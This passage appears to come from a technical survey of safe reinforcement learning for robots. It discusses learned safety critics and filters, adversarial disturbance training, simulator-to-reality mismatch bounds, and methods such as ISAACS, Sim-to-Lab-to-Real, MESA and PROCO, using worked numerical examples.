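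- The pre-training data cover all states and actions that occur during fine-tuning.
- In every state that is not a failure, some action has a chance of leading to another state that is not a failure.

A neural network cannot estimate risk exactly, and using the unfiltered policy in the training targets moves its estimates further from the filtered policy's true risk.

The assumption about direct failures excludes small risks, which are common in practice. When noise disturbs an agent's movements, the chance of slipping into a pit shrinks gradually with distance, so at some distance the chance is positive but below the threshold. These risks add up over an episode. With SQRL's default settings, an agent with a 4.7% chance of falling at every step would have a discounted risk just under 0.1, so the filter would allow its actions even though the agent would fall in about three quarters of 30-step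 episodes.

The training data may not cover the target tasks, because they require a higher speed or a larger rotation than the robot practised. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest further study of out-of-distribution actions.

The assumption that some action always avoids failure is false wherever there are doomed states, because every action in the last state before the failure leads to it. Even where the assumption holds, the filter may reject every action, as it does one step from the drop with a threshold of 0.05.

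### An opponent that searches for failures

Exploring at random finds common failures quickly but can miss those that require an unlucky sequence of events. Suppose a disturbance can change the braking car's speed by up to 0.2 at every step. If the disturbances are random and average zero, the stopping distance from speed 10 is about 45 metres, with a standard deviation of about 2 metres. A driver who starts braking 54 metres from the line practically always stops in time. But if every disturbance speeds the car up by the full 0.2, the car needs 57.6 metres to stop and crosses the line. A learner that simulated random disturbances would almost certainly never see this.

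Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train an opponent that looks for such sequences. They build on Fisac and colleagues' reachability method, in which the critic learns how far from failure the system can stay. In ISAACS, the opponent chooses a disturbance d at every step, within a fixed bound, and tries to make that distance as small as possible. Without a discount, the value of a state is

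V(s) = max over a of min over d of min{l(s), V(s′)}

where l(s) is again the signed distance to failure. A positive value means that the controller can avoid failure whatever the opponent does. The critic takes the state, the action and the disturbance as inputs, and learns from the target

y = (1 − γ) l(s′) + γ min{l(s′), Q(s′, a′, d′)}

Here a′ and d′ are the choices of the current controller and opponent in the next state. The learner adjusts the controller to raise Q and the opponent to lower it, with an entropy bonus for both. It updates the opponent more often than the controller so the opponent can adapt to the controller's latest weaknesses.

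A controller that always faces the same opponent may learn to beat only that one. The program therefore keeps a ranking of past controllers and opponents and lets them play against each other. At the start of each training episode it draws an opponent from the ranking, favouring those that cause the most failures.

### How close the opponent comes to the worst case

Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car that had to avoid obstacles on a straight road. The car's state has only five numbers, so they could compute the correct values on a grid. The grid had 91 million cells and took up 0.7 GB, while the ISAACS networks had 69,634 parameters and took up 284 KB. They don't report how long the training took.

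Compared with the grid, the critic had a miss rate of 1.4% and a false-alarm rate of 20.4%. Despite the low miss rate, the controller failed under the true worst-case disturbance from 10.4% of the states where the best controller would have stayed safe. The learned opponent was also weaker than the true worst case. It did not defeat the controller from 12% of the states where the worst-case disturbance would. Still, ISAACS was far more robust than a controller trained with random disturbances, and with the largest training disturbances it came close to the best possible controller.

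They then used the results of training to filter the actions of a separate task policy, while the worst-case disturbance from the grid attacked the car:

| The filter allows an action if | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| the critic's value is at least 0 | 94% |
| the critic's value is at least 0.05 | 100% |
| the car survives a simulated run against the learned opponent | 99% |
| the car survives every permitted disturbance for the next 50 steps | 100% |

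The table covers only runs that started in states from which the ISAACS controller could stay safe. The margin of 0.05 worked as well as the most thorough check, but a designer would have to find the right margin by trial and error, which is difficult before the real system is running.

Only the check against every permitted disturbance comes with a proof. The program computes every state the car could reach if it took the proposed action and then followed the learned controller, under any disturbance within the bound, and allows the action only if none of those states is a failure. The proof therefore holds even if the critic and opponent are inaccurate, but it requires a model of the car at run time and a correct bound on the disturbances.

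### Robots that nobody can check on a grid

Larger systems have no exact solution to compare with. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of training to a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state dimensions. The opponent could push the robot's body anywhere and in any direction with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot failed when a corner of its body came within 10 cm of the ground.

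They trained the opponent a second time, using actions from many controllers saved during several training runs. This was necessary because an opponent trained against one controller learns to exploit that controller, but a filter has to evaluate whatever actions a task policy proposes.

The filter uses the safety value as a control barrier function, so it limits how much of that value the robot may lose in one step. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with this filter. It stayed safe in 38% of trials with a filter that switches to a fallback controller at the last moment, and in 16% with no filter. The switching filter reacts so late that small errors in the critic become dangerous, and its frequent switching kept the robot from making much progress.

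The perfect score may overstate the filter's safety, because the learned opponent that the filter uses to predict the worst push also delivered the pushes in the test. A different attacker might find pushes that the filter does not predict. Even against this opponent, 50 safe trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

Training against an opponent can also become unstable, because each side keeps adapting to the other. *MAGICS* (2024) changes how the two sides learn and proves that training then converges to a local equilibrium, though the opponent may not have found the worst disturbance overall.

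The bound on the opponent also matters, because an opponent that could cancel the car's brakes completely would doom every moving car at any distance, and the critic could not separate good driving from bad. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) tests a related idea for driving policies, without a safety critic. In adversarial test scenarios, a policy trained on replayed traffic crashed in 18.7% of cases, and one trained on scenarios from an adversarial generator crashed in 16.0%. Restricting the generator to solvable scenarios lowered the rate to 14.8%. Choosing among these scenarios according to how much the policy could learn from them lowered it to 11.8%. With this method, the policy's crash rate fell below 16% in 41% fewer training steps than with the basic generator. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

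### Task actions that the critic never sees

Training an agent only to stay safe leaves a gap in the critic's data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot handling a bag. A policy trained only for safety may never grasp the bag, so the critic learns almost nothing about dragging it along the table. But a task policy will propose actions like this, and the filter will have to evaluate them. Out-of-distribution actions can therefore be a problem even when the learner can generate unlimited data.

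SQRL has less of this problem, because its critic learns from a filtered task policy. *FAITH* (2026) also keeps the filter on while training its task policy, which learns only from the reward. A separate backup policy supplies low-harm actions for the critic's targets. If the critic learns from the same runs, its data contain the task policy's actions, but its targets still assume cautious actions afterward. *FAITH* calls the result a practical estimate, not a formal certificate, because of approximation errors and the discount.

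Another way to include task actions is to record some before training starts. *CrossSafe* (2026), which trains a shared safety filter for several robots, begins with 500 trajectories from ordinary task controllers, 20 for each combination of five robots and five tasks. Some end in collisions. The learner adds new trajectories throughout training, which takes two days on one GPU.

### Thousands of simulations at once

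Modern graphics processors can run thousands of copies of a simulation in parallel. This shortens training but makes it harder to estimate risks that build up over a whole episode. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) studies this problem for policies with a limit on total cost. In its experiments, each of the 2,000 to 8,000 copies runs for only ten steps before the learner updates the policy.

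Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and all copies start together. The first update then uses steps 1 to 10, the second uses steps 11 to 20, and so on. The total cost of an episode can't be computed until the hundredth update, and it combines costs from 100 different policies.

Lim and Yoo instead start groups of copies at different points in the episode. With 100 groups, every update includes all parts of an episode, and the learner can add up the average costs of the 100 segments. One error remains because each segment's starting state still depends on what earlier policies did. They add an estimate of this error to the cost, along with a margin for sampling error. In their tests, the sampling margin accounted for most of the improvement.

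They also tried a second way of estimating the cost, which averages a cost critic's predictions over the same states. In one task, a simulated car had to reach goals with a cost limit of 25 per episode:

| Method | Copies | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All start together | 2,000 | 29.1 | 65.9 |
| Staggered, observed costs | 2,000 | 18.5 | 14.4 |
| Staggered, observed costs | 4,000 | 24.4 | 18.4 |
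| Staggered, observed costs | 8,000 | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| Staggered, critic's estimates | 2,000 | 22.7 | 22.2 |
| Staggered, critic's estimates | 4,000 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| Staggered, critic's estimates | 8,000 | 31.2 | 26.4 |

More copies reduce the sampling error, so the margin shrinks and the policy can use more of its cost limit. With the critic's estimates, the cost went over the limit at 4,000 and 8,000 copies, so more simulation did not remove the critic's bias. Lim and Yoo point out that the critic learns from short runs and uses its own predictions for the rest of the episode, and that their margin doesn't allow for errors in those predictions.

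Parallel simulation also used data less efficiently. For the same total number of steps, its policies usually earned less reward than policies trained with a few copies of the simulator that ran complete episodes. But with 8,000 copies, training reached a similar reward in much less time.

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) trains action filters, which Lim and Yoo did not test. It trains them in parallel simulation for a robot hand that must not drop an object. Standard soft actor-critic was not designed for thousands of parallel simulations, so the paper uses a variant called FlashSAC, whose critic predicts a distribution of safety values. The filter uses the average of the worst part of this distribution. Suppose the critic predicts a safety value of 5 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, where negative values mean failure. The average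 is 4, which looks safe, but the average of the worst 20% is 0, and the average of the worst 10% is −5. The designer can make the filter more cautious by averaging over a smaller share of the worst outcomes, without training a new critic.

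## When the simulator differs from the real system

A critic trained in a simulator learns how dangerous actions are in that simulator. Suppose the simulated cart slips with probability 0.1, but the real platform is wetter and the cart slips with probability 0.2. For a careful driver, moving "out" at three steps from the drop then has a real risk of 0.0625, but the critic's estimate is about 0.012, so a filter with a threshold of 0.05 allows the move. More simulated rollouts only bring the estimate closer to 0.012.

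### Four kinds of mismatch

The wet platform is a mismatch in dynamics, where the same state and action lead to different next states in the simulator and the real system. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes such a mismatch for a robot that learned in simulation to move objects and people, for example from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulator computed each motor's torque from a simple formula. The real robot used a controller whose exact equations the researchers didn't know, and it produced substantially different torques during the same movement.

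The simulator's observations can differ from the real system's even if its physics is right. If the cart's sensor overstates the distance to the drop by one step, even a perfect critic returns the risk for three steps away when the cart is two steps away. The filter then allows a move with a risk of 0.111. Delays have a similar effect. The humanoid robot in *FAITH* gets ten laser scans per second, while its filter runs 50 times per second and reuses the latest scan. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between scans.

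The definition of failure can also differ between the simulator and the real system. *OopsieVerse* (2026) gives every simulated object a health value that falls when the robot damages the object. Researchers can't measure this value on a real object, so in the real tests they recorded whether they could see damage, such as a toppled fragile object or water on a laptop. A critic trained to predict lost health would therefore predict something slightly different from the visible damage recorded in these tests.

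The simulator may have no way of representing a failure. In *Into My Arms*, the simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, and some policies learned to push against it hard enough to tip over a real one. The researchers had to notice this danger before they could correct for it. They then enlarged the chair's collision shape in the simulator, and the robot no longer touched the real chair.

Srinivasan and colleagues allow the dynamics to differ between practice and the target task but use the same failure indicator in both. Their guarantee also assumes that practice covers everything the agent will meet later.

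*MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three robot policies in matching simulated and real scenes, with 30 runs for each of 12 combinations of policy and conditions. Success rates in simulation and reality were closely correlated (r = 0.91), but violation rates were not (r = 0.09). The same kinds of accident, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, happened in both settings but at different rates. With only 12 points, the true correlation between violation rates could still be about 0.6. The result is still worrying for safety critics, because a risk threshold limits how often failures happen.

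### A bound on the error

Small errors in a simulator's dynamics can add up to a large error in the critic. To see how large, let V(s) be a fixed policy's discounted failure probability from state s in the real system, and let V̂(s) be the same quantity in the simulator.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose the distance between the simulator's and the real system's next-state distributions is at most ε for every state and action, where ε now measures the simulator's error, not the risk threshold. If the cart slips with probability 0.1 in the simulator and 0.101 in reality, ε is 0.001.

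In a failure state, V and V̂ are both 1. In any other state, the critic's equation gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · (E[V(s′)] − Ê[V̂(s′)])

where E averages over the real next states and Ê over the simulated ones. Adding and subtracting E[V̂(s′)] splits the difference in two:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · E[V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ · (E[V̂(s′)] − Ê[V̂(s′)])

Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. The first term is then at most γD. The second compares the averages of one function under two distributions, and since the function lies between 0 and 1, it is at most γε. So D ≤ γD + γε, which gives

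D ≤ γε / (1 − γ)

The same limit applies to the risk of a single action. The limit is 0.099 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, so an action with a simulated risk of 0.06 could have a real risk of up to 0.159. That is above the threshold of 0.15 that Thananjeyan and colleagues used in their maze.

Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits the classic version to Kearns and Singh, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves one for rewards in the same way.

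### When the bound is loose

The bound is nearly exact for a machine that never fails in simulation but breaks down with probability 0.001 at every real step, which gives a true discounted risk of 0.090. But for the careful cart driver, the bound is about 80 times too high. If the slip probability is 0.101 instead of 0.1, the risk one step from the drop rises by only 0.0012, because the driver usually moves away from the edge, and an extra slip farther from it does little harm.

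The bound also becomes useless when ε is large. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05 it is 4.95, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains that the usual proof counts the same share of probability as wrong again at every step, so the errors can add up to more than 1. But the real and simulated trajectories can separate only once, and accounting for this lowers the bound to γε/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), which is 0.83 in this example and never exceeds 1.

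If a system has no randomness, even a tiny simulator error makes ε equal to 1. For example, if the real car's brakes lower its speed by 0.99 per step instead of 1, the simulated and real next states never match. The bound then allows any error, even though the real car needs only about half a metre more to stop from speed 10.

*MoMA* (2024) proves a version that replaces the largest distance with an average over the states and actions that the policy visits, so errors elsewhere don't count. This helps if the agent stays far from danger, but a filter also has to judge actions that the policy rarely takes.

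None of these versions helps with a failure that the simulator lacks. The derivation assumed that V and V̂ are both 1 in failure states, so both systems must use the same failure indicator. The general lemma in *An Optimal Tightness Bound* has an extra term for differences in reward. A failure indicator can only be 0 or 1, so a disagreement in a single state makes this term at least 1, the largest possible error in a probability.

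A designer could include tipping as a possible next state and count its probability in ε, but someone would have to measure that probability. It takes about 3,000 real attempts without tipping to show with 95% confidence that an action tips the chair less than once in 1,000 attempts.

### What the remedies assume

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which draws new values for parameters such as friction, mass and camera angle in each episode. It assumes that the real system lies within the range of these values. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) checks actions by simulating them under uncertain parameters. It warns against relying on a single best guess for each parameter, though its experiments varied only two.

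Randomisation can also hide a danger by averaging over it. Suppose half the simulated platforms cause slips with probability 0.05 and the other half with probability 0.2. For a careful driver, moving "out" at three steps has a risk of 0.003 on the first kind and 0.0625 on the second, or 0.033 on average. A critic whose only input is the cart's position, trained on equal data from both kinds in every state, learns an even lower value of 0.020 because its equation treats slips as independent, although a cart that has just slipped is probably on a slippery platform. Adding a short history of recent movements to the input would let the critic infer which kind of platform the cart is on.

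Randomisation may not always be necessary. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues transferred a walking policy directly from simulation to a four-legged Laikago robot without it, although earlier work with the same robot had suggested that randomisation was needed.

Training against worst-case disturbances covers any error in the dynamics that stays within the opponent's limits. If the opponent can change the braking car's speed by 0.2 per step, the critic learns to allow 57.6 metres for stopping from speed 10, which is enough if the real brakes have lost a fifth of their force. That distance is too short if the brakes respond two steps late, because the car then needs 65 metres.

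Lowering the threshold is simpler, but it assumes the critic's error is small and its risk estimates for dangerous actions are already noticeably above zero. To guarantee a real risk below 0.1 using the bound of 0.099, the designer would have to reject every action with a simulated risk above 0.001. This would block even the careful action two steps from the drop. And if the simulator cannot represent a failure, the critic may rate the action that causes it at exactly 0, which passes any threshold.

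Real data can correct all four kinds of mismatch, but only where the data include the relevant situations and failures. How much the critic can learn before it reaches the real system matters in practice, because earlier learning can reduce the number of real accidents it has to learn from.

### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds an intermediate stage between the simulator and the real world. The robot first trains in "Sim", where collisions don't matter, and then in the more realistic "Lab", where it should avoid collisions. "Real" is deployment. The idea comes from engineering practice, such as trying out autonomous cars on a test track. In the experiments, however, Lab was another simulation, because the method needs hundreds of different rooms.

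The robot had to reach a target in a room using camera images and the target's distance and direction. Hsu and colleagues trained a task policy, a backup policy and a safety critic. The critic predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes the proposed action and the safest available actions after that. It uses Fisac and colleagues' equation with the sign reversed, so a value of 0 or more predicts a collision. The discount rises gradually from 0.8 toward 1. The critic acts as a shield, because the backup policy takes over if the value exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of −0.10, the task policy keeps control only if the predicted clearance is at least 0.10.

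In Sim, the rooms had random obstacles or furniture, and the more realistic version also randomised the camera's tilt. At the start of training, the shield was off, and the backup policy chose all actions in the simple rooms and about half in the furnished ones. The program gradually gave more control to the task policy and switched the shield on more often. Using the shield from the start halved collisions in Sim, but the robot explored less and later succeeded less often.

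In each episode, the task policy also receives a random vector, and a bonus in Sim encourages it to take different routes for different vectors. In Lab, the networks stay fixed and the shield stays on, and the learner changes only how often each vector comes up. Compared with earlier methods, this reduced safety violations during Lab training by 4% to 77%, depending on the setting. A simpler version of the method caused 11% to 65% more violations in Lab when it wasn't trained in Sim first.

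### What the guarantee says

The guarantee comes from a theory called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It gives a lower limit on average success in new rooms, based on success in the N rooms used for Lab training:

success in new rooms ≥ success in Lab rooms − √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

KL measures how far Lab training has moved the distribution of vectors from the one used in Sim. A policy that changes a lot may have adapted only to the particular Lab rooms, so it gets a larger deduction. Hsu and colleagues set δ, the probability that the guarantee fails because of an unlucky choice of rooms, to 0.01.

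With 1,000 rooms, the deduction is at least 0.066 even if Lab training changes nothing. With 100 rooms, it is at least 0.195. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of the formula. The same calculation for safety gives an upper limit on the share of runs with a collision. They tested both limits in simulated rooms that the robot had not seen before, using 1,000 Lab rooms in each setting:

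| Lab setting | Success, guaranteed | Success, measured | Collisions, guaranteed limit | Collisions, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rooms, as in Sim | 87.6% | 94.5% | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple rooms, faster robot | 82.0% | 88.0% | 16.5% | 11.3% |
| Simple rooms, required direction at the target | 75.7% | 85.1% | 11.6% | 6.1% |
| Furnished rooms, densely packed | 62.3% | 70.3% | 37.0% | 29.1% |
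| Furnished rooms, realistic layout | 70.1% | 78.6% | 29.2% | 20.6% |

The guarantee held in every setting, but most people would consider a 29% limit on collisions far from safe. The limit also applies only to the average across rooms, so the robot could collide every time in some rooms.

In the real tests, a four-legged robot made three runs in each of ten locations in a university building. It reached the target in 23 of the 30 runs, collided in 4 and failed to finish in 3. With SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, it reached the target in 20 runs and collided in 10. A policy trained for the same kind of guarantee, but without a shield, reached the target in 13 runs and collided in 17.

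The improvement over the unshielded policy is clear. The gap between 4 and 10 collisions is less certain, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one comparison in eight. Hsu and colleagues say that the robot results validate the guarantee, but 4 collisions in 30 runs are compatible with a true collision rate from about 4% to 31%. The guarantee also assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, which were simulated, so it doesn't cover the step to the real world.

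All three unfinished runs were in the same location, where the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the middle of the room. With a threshold of −0.05 instead of −0.10, the robot reached the target there. But in simulated rooms with realistic layouts, the same change lowered the success rate from 78.6% to 67.8%.

### Adapting from a small dataset

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a critic to adapt quickly to new dynamics. It starts with recorded data from several environments that differ in, for example, pole length or which robot joint has lost power. The failure states are the same in every environment, but the actions that lead to them differ.

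An obvious approach is to pool the data and train one critic, then adjust it to the new environment. MESA instead uses meta-learning, which trains the critic's starting parameters ψ for the adjustment itself. For each training environment, the learner takes one trial step on a batch of data:

ψ′ = ψ − α∇L(ψ)

Here L is the critic's usual error and α is the step size. The learner then measures the error of the adjusted critic ψ′ on more data from the same environment and changes the original ψ to reduce that error. After many repetitions, a few steps on a small dataset are enough to produce a useful critic for a new environment. Luo and colleagues also use this small dataset to train a recovery policy. The agent then learns its task as in *Recovery RL*, while the critic and the recovery policy continue to learn.

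The small datasets still contained many violations:

| Task | Transitions per training environment | Violations | Transitions in the new environment | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 10,000 | 680 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 10,000 | 1,200 | about 200 | 36 |
| Pole of changed length | about 20,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Two-legged runner, disabled joint | about 400,000 | 14,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
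| Four-legged runner, disabled joint | about 400,000 | 113,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

MESA reduced violations in the new environment by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar task performance. The advantage was largest for the two running robots. In the navigation tasks, the pooled critic did almost as well, probably because the change in dynamics hardly affected which actions were safe. MESA also had fewer violations than the pooled critic when a joint lost only part of its power, even though the training data only included disabled joints that had lost all power.

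For the two-legged runner, a quarter of the new data (about ten episodes) was enough, but the critic became noticeably worse with an eighth. If violations were as common in the quarter as in the full set, it contained about 600. The number of falls was lower, because the recordings continued after a violation and a robot lying on the floor adds a new one at every step. A random policy collected the data, and few owners would let one control an expensive robot for ten episodes. All of the environments were simulated, so the experiments didn't test how well MESA would adapt from a simulator to a real machine.

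### Tests on real robots

Several projects in 2026 have put critics or filters trained in simulation on real robots, but most tested only whether the complete system behaved well. Such tests are weak evidence about the critic, because a good task policy or a generous safety margin can hide its errors. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot can still place objects accurately on real hardware while exceeding its force limits, or succeed as usual while its safety system reacts too late.

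*SafeLoop* (2026) reports the most runs on a real robot. Its system predicts developing hazards and returns a two-armed robot to an earlier safe position. The researchers trained the decision rule for when to do this in simulation and transferred it unchanged. The rule receives only four risk categories, not camera images, which protects it from differences between simulated and real images. The part that assigns the categories uses images, and the researchers retrained it on labelled real ones. In 25 runs on each of three tasks, including folding cloth and stacking cups, the system reduced hazards by about 78% without lowering the success rate. This result reflects the predictor, the decision rule and the policy's second attempt together, so it doesn't show the predictor's error rate.

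*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) ran ten trials per method on a wheeled robot among randomly placed obstacles. The best planner without a filter succeeded in seven. With a filter, the critic's value sometimes became slightly negative, which should mean that a collision was unavoidable. The robot did not collide because it treated obstacles as larger than they were, and this margin compensated for the error. The paper describes the experiment as a demonstration, not a statistical comparison.

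The hardware tests in *FAITH* are also demonstrations, without failure rates or measurements of how sensor noise and delays affected the filter. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested a filter that changes a four-legged robot's walking actions so that the robot jumps over a gap and lands safely. A real robot reproduced the jump, but the evidence that the filter beats simpler ones comes from 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, in which an opponent pushed the robot with up to 30 newtons of force.

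A critic's errors are hard to measure on a real robot because a filter prevents the outcomes that would reveal them. To find false alarms, someone has to record what happens when the robot acts despite the critic's warnings.

Among these projects, only *λ-Reachability* trained critics in simulation and then scored their predictions on recordings of a real humanoid robot, which people pushed or threw balls at. The parameter λ sets how many steps the training targets look ahead before relying on the critic's own estimates, with an average of 1/(1 − λ). When people pushed the robot, the best critic used λ = 0.5, or two steps, and critics with longer horizons lost some of their advantage. The paper suggests that noisy readings from the robot's own sensors made its future harder to predict than in simulation. With the thrown balls, longer horizons worked about as well as in simulation, probably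 because a motion-capture system tracked the balls precisely and their flight was smooth.

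## Generating failures with a model learned from data

A learned dynamics model, or world model, is trained on recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and action. Unlike a hand-built simulator, it doesn't require anyone to write down how the system behaves. The learner can use the model to simulate actions that don't appear in the data, including fatal ones, and train the critic on the results.

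### From a log to a synthetic failure

The learner first fits a model T̂ to the recorded transitions, for example by reducing the squared error

‖T̂(s, a) − s′‖²

The method starts from a recorded state, chooses an action that may differ from the recorded one, and uses the learned model to predict the next state. Repeating this from the predicted state gives a longer rollout. A failure indicator labels each predicted state, and the critic trains on both these synthetic transitions and the real ones.

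Suppose the cart drivers chose "out" at many distances from the drop, but never from one step away. A model trained on their rides can learn that "out" always moves the cart one step nearer, and so correctly predict that from there it will reach position 0. The critic could not have extended its own risk estimates this way, because the risk of "out" jumps from 0.111 at two steps from the drop to 1 at one step.

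The model still doesn't show whether position 0 is a drop or a painted line. That information has to come from another source, and the methods below differ mainly in which source they use.

### How errors grow

Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so small errors add up. Suppose a model of the braking car overestimates the braking by a tenth, predicting that speed falls by 1.1 per step instead of 1. If the car starts 44 metres from the line at speed 10, its predicted position is off by 0.1 metres after one step and by 4.5 metres after nine. The model predicts that the car stops 3.5 metres before the line, but the real car crosses it. A critic trained on these rollouts would rate a doomed state as safe.

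The model's errors usually get worse once a rollout leaves the region covered by the log, because no data constrains the predictions there. They also tend to make the critic underestimate danger, because a critic that scores each state by its safest continuation will count any action that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

### Failures described in words

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan et al., 2026) presents PROCO, a method for logs with few or no failures. Its motivating example is a robot whose operator stops it whenever it is about to hit something. The log contains no collisions, but in the last states before each stop, the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if the operator hadn't intervened. FISOR, the hazard critic described earlier, labels all of the recorded states safe.

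PROCO defines failure using a short program that labels any observation as safe or unsafe. A language model writes the program from an explanation of what each number in the robot's observation means, a description of the safety rule, and an instruction to be a little more cautious than the rule.

The learner checks that this program labels all of a small set of real unsafe samples as unsafe, and that it labels between 10% and 30% of the safe log as unsafe. If the program fails either check, the language model receives the result and writes a new version, up to ten times.

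PROCO trains seven dynamics models on the log and keeps the five that predict held-out data best. Rollouts start from recorded states and use the current policy's actions with random noise added. A transition counts as unsafe if any of the five models predicts an unsafe next state. PROCO keeps only rollouts that contain a failure and uses them to train the safety critic, whose targets are based on the worst of the five predictions. It trains the policy only on the log.

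### Why one step is enough

Xue and colleagues prove a bound that explains their choice of rollout length. Let h be a state's label, which is low if the state is safe and high if it is a failure. For a doomed state, the critic's value is at least

(1 − γᵗ) · h_min + γᵗ · E[h(sₜ)] − γᵗ · t · K · δ

where t is the step at which failure is most likely. E[h(sₜ)] is the average label the real system would have after t steps, δ is the model's error per step, and K limits how much an error in the predicted states can change the average label. The critic recognises the state as doomed if its value is positive.

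With FISOR's labels of −1 and 25, K is 26. If γ = 0.99 and failure is certain after nine steps, the bound is positive only if δ is below about 0.11. If failure is one step away, δ can be as high as 0.96. (These figures take δ to be the total variation distance. Xue and colleagues define it through a different measure, the KL divergence, for which the last term would need a square root.)

The bound favours short rollouts, which are possible because the cautious cost function also counts states close to a failure as unsafe. A state from which failure is unavoidable is then fewer steps away from an unsafe one. PROCO therefore uses single-step rollouts, and the critic's equation propagates the resulting costs back to earlier recorded states.

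This works best if the log contains states close to failure. The test data did, because Xue and colleagues made them by removing unsafe data from the public collection of Liu and colleagues, which left many of the approaches to danger. If a log came from operators who always stayed far from danger, one-step rollouts from it would rarely reach a real failure. The language model would also have to widen its margin until it flagged harmless states, to meet the rule that at least 10% of the log must count as unsafe.

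### Results on safe logs

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three offline methods, FISOR, LSPC and CAPS, and tested the combinations on 12 navigation tasks and five tasks with a speed limit, all from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments. The table uses the same reward and cost scales as the earlier benchmark results, with a cost limit of 10 units per episode.

| Method | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO |
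|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 0.19 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.11 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 0.14 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

The large gain in safety comes with a large loss of reward. With FISOR and PROCO, the agent's reward was below 0.1 in nine of the 17 tasks, so in many tasks it was safe partly because it did very little. The stated goal is to avoid every violation, but an average cost of 0.60 still means six units of cost per episode.

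Most of the improvement came from the cost function. When Xue and colleagues used it only to relabel the log, without any rollouts, the average cost was 1.27, far below FISOR's 10.70. But only seven tasks were within the limit, compared with 15 when the dynamics model also generated failures.

Longer rollouts raised the average cost from 0.60 with one step to 0.87 with two and 4.41 with five. All of the increase at five steps came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. In one task with a car and buttons, the cost rose from 0.99 to 13.28. Five steps did not raise the cost in the speed-limit tasks, where the model is more accurate.

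When Xue and colleagues also trained the policy and the reward critic on the synthetic data, the cost stayed about the same (0.58), but the reward fell from 0.14 to 0.05. The model's errors therefore did less harm when the synthetic data was used to train only the safety critic.

PROCO remained useful when the dataset included a modest number of real failures. With a tenth of the original unsafe data restored, FISOR's average cost was still about 7, compared with about 0.75 for PROCO. With all of it restored, PROCO was safer than FISOR but earned less reward.

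Xue and colleagues also prove that adding PROCO to another method never changes that method's critic's rating of a recorded state from unsafe to safe. This doesn't guarantee a safer policy. In one walking-robot task, adding PROCO raised the cost of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83 and that of LSPC from 0 to 2.08.

### What the language model contributes

A safe log doesn't define failure, so the language model turns a sentence describing failure into a program that does. A person could also write this program, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge, so the language model mainly saves labour. In one environment, up to ten rounds of writing and checking took 12 minutes, while the whole training took less than three hours on one graphics processor.

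The language model does not set suitable safety margins without feedback. In one task, the robot has to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and must not touch pillars. The first program used thresholds of 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 metres for pillars, and flagged 2% of the safe log. After feedback that this was too little, the language model raised the thresholds to 0.6 and 0.75 metres, which flagged 40%. The final version used 0.45 and 0.6 metres. These thresholds depend on the required share of flagged data as much as on any knowledge of hazards.

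Real failures can also reveal problems that a written rule leaves out. A two-legged robot had to stay below a speed of 2.34, and the first program left a 5% margin, flagging any speed above 95% of that limit. It missed two of the 100 unsafe samples, because the observation only includes the speed at the end of a step, and the robot may have moved faster during it. A 10% margin still missed one sample, so the language model increased the margin to 15%.

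If the program is too cautious, the agent loses reward. If it leaves out a kind of failure, the critic may learn to treat the states involved as safe, and a better dynamics model won't help. The check on unsafe samples catches the omission only if the samples include that kind of failure. When Xue and colleagues removed both checks, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.45, and only eight of the 17 tasks stayed within the limit. The choice of language model also affected the cost, which was almost the same with o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro but rose to 0.97 with DeepSeek R1.

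The main experiments therefore relied on 100 real failures per task, even though the critic did not train on them directly. PROCO also needs a rule that a program can evaluate from the observation, so it cannot handle failures visible only in camera images. Language models that process images are not accurate enough to write such a program, and running such a model on every image would cost too much.

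### Failures that only a camera shows

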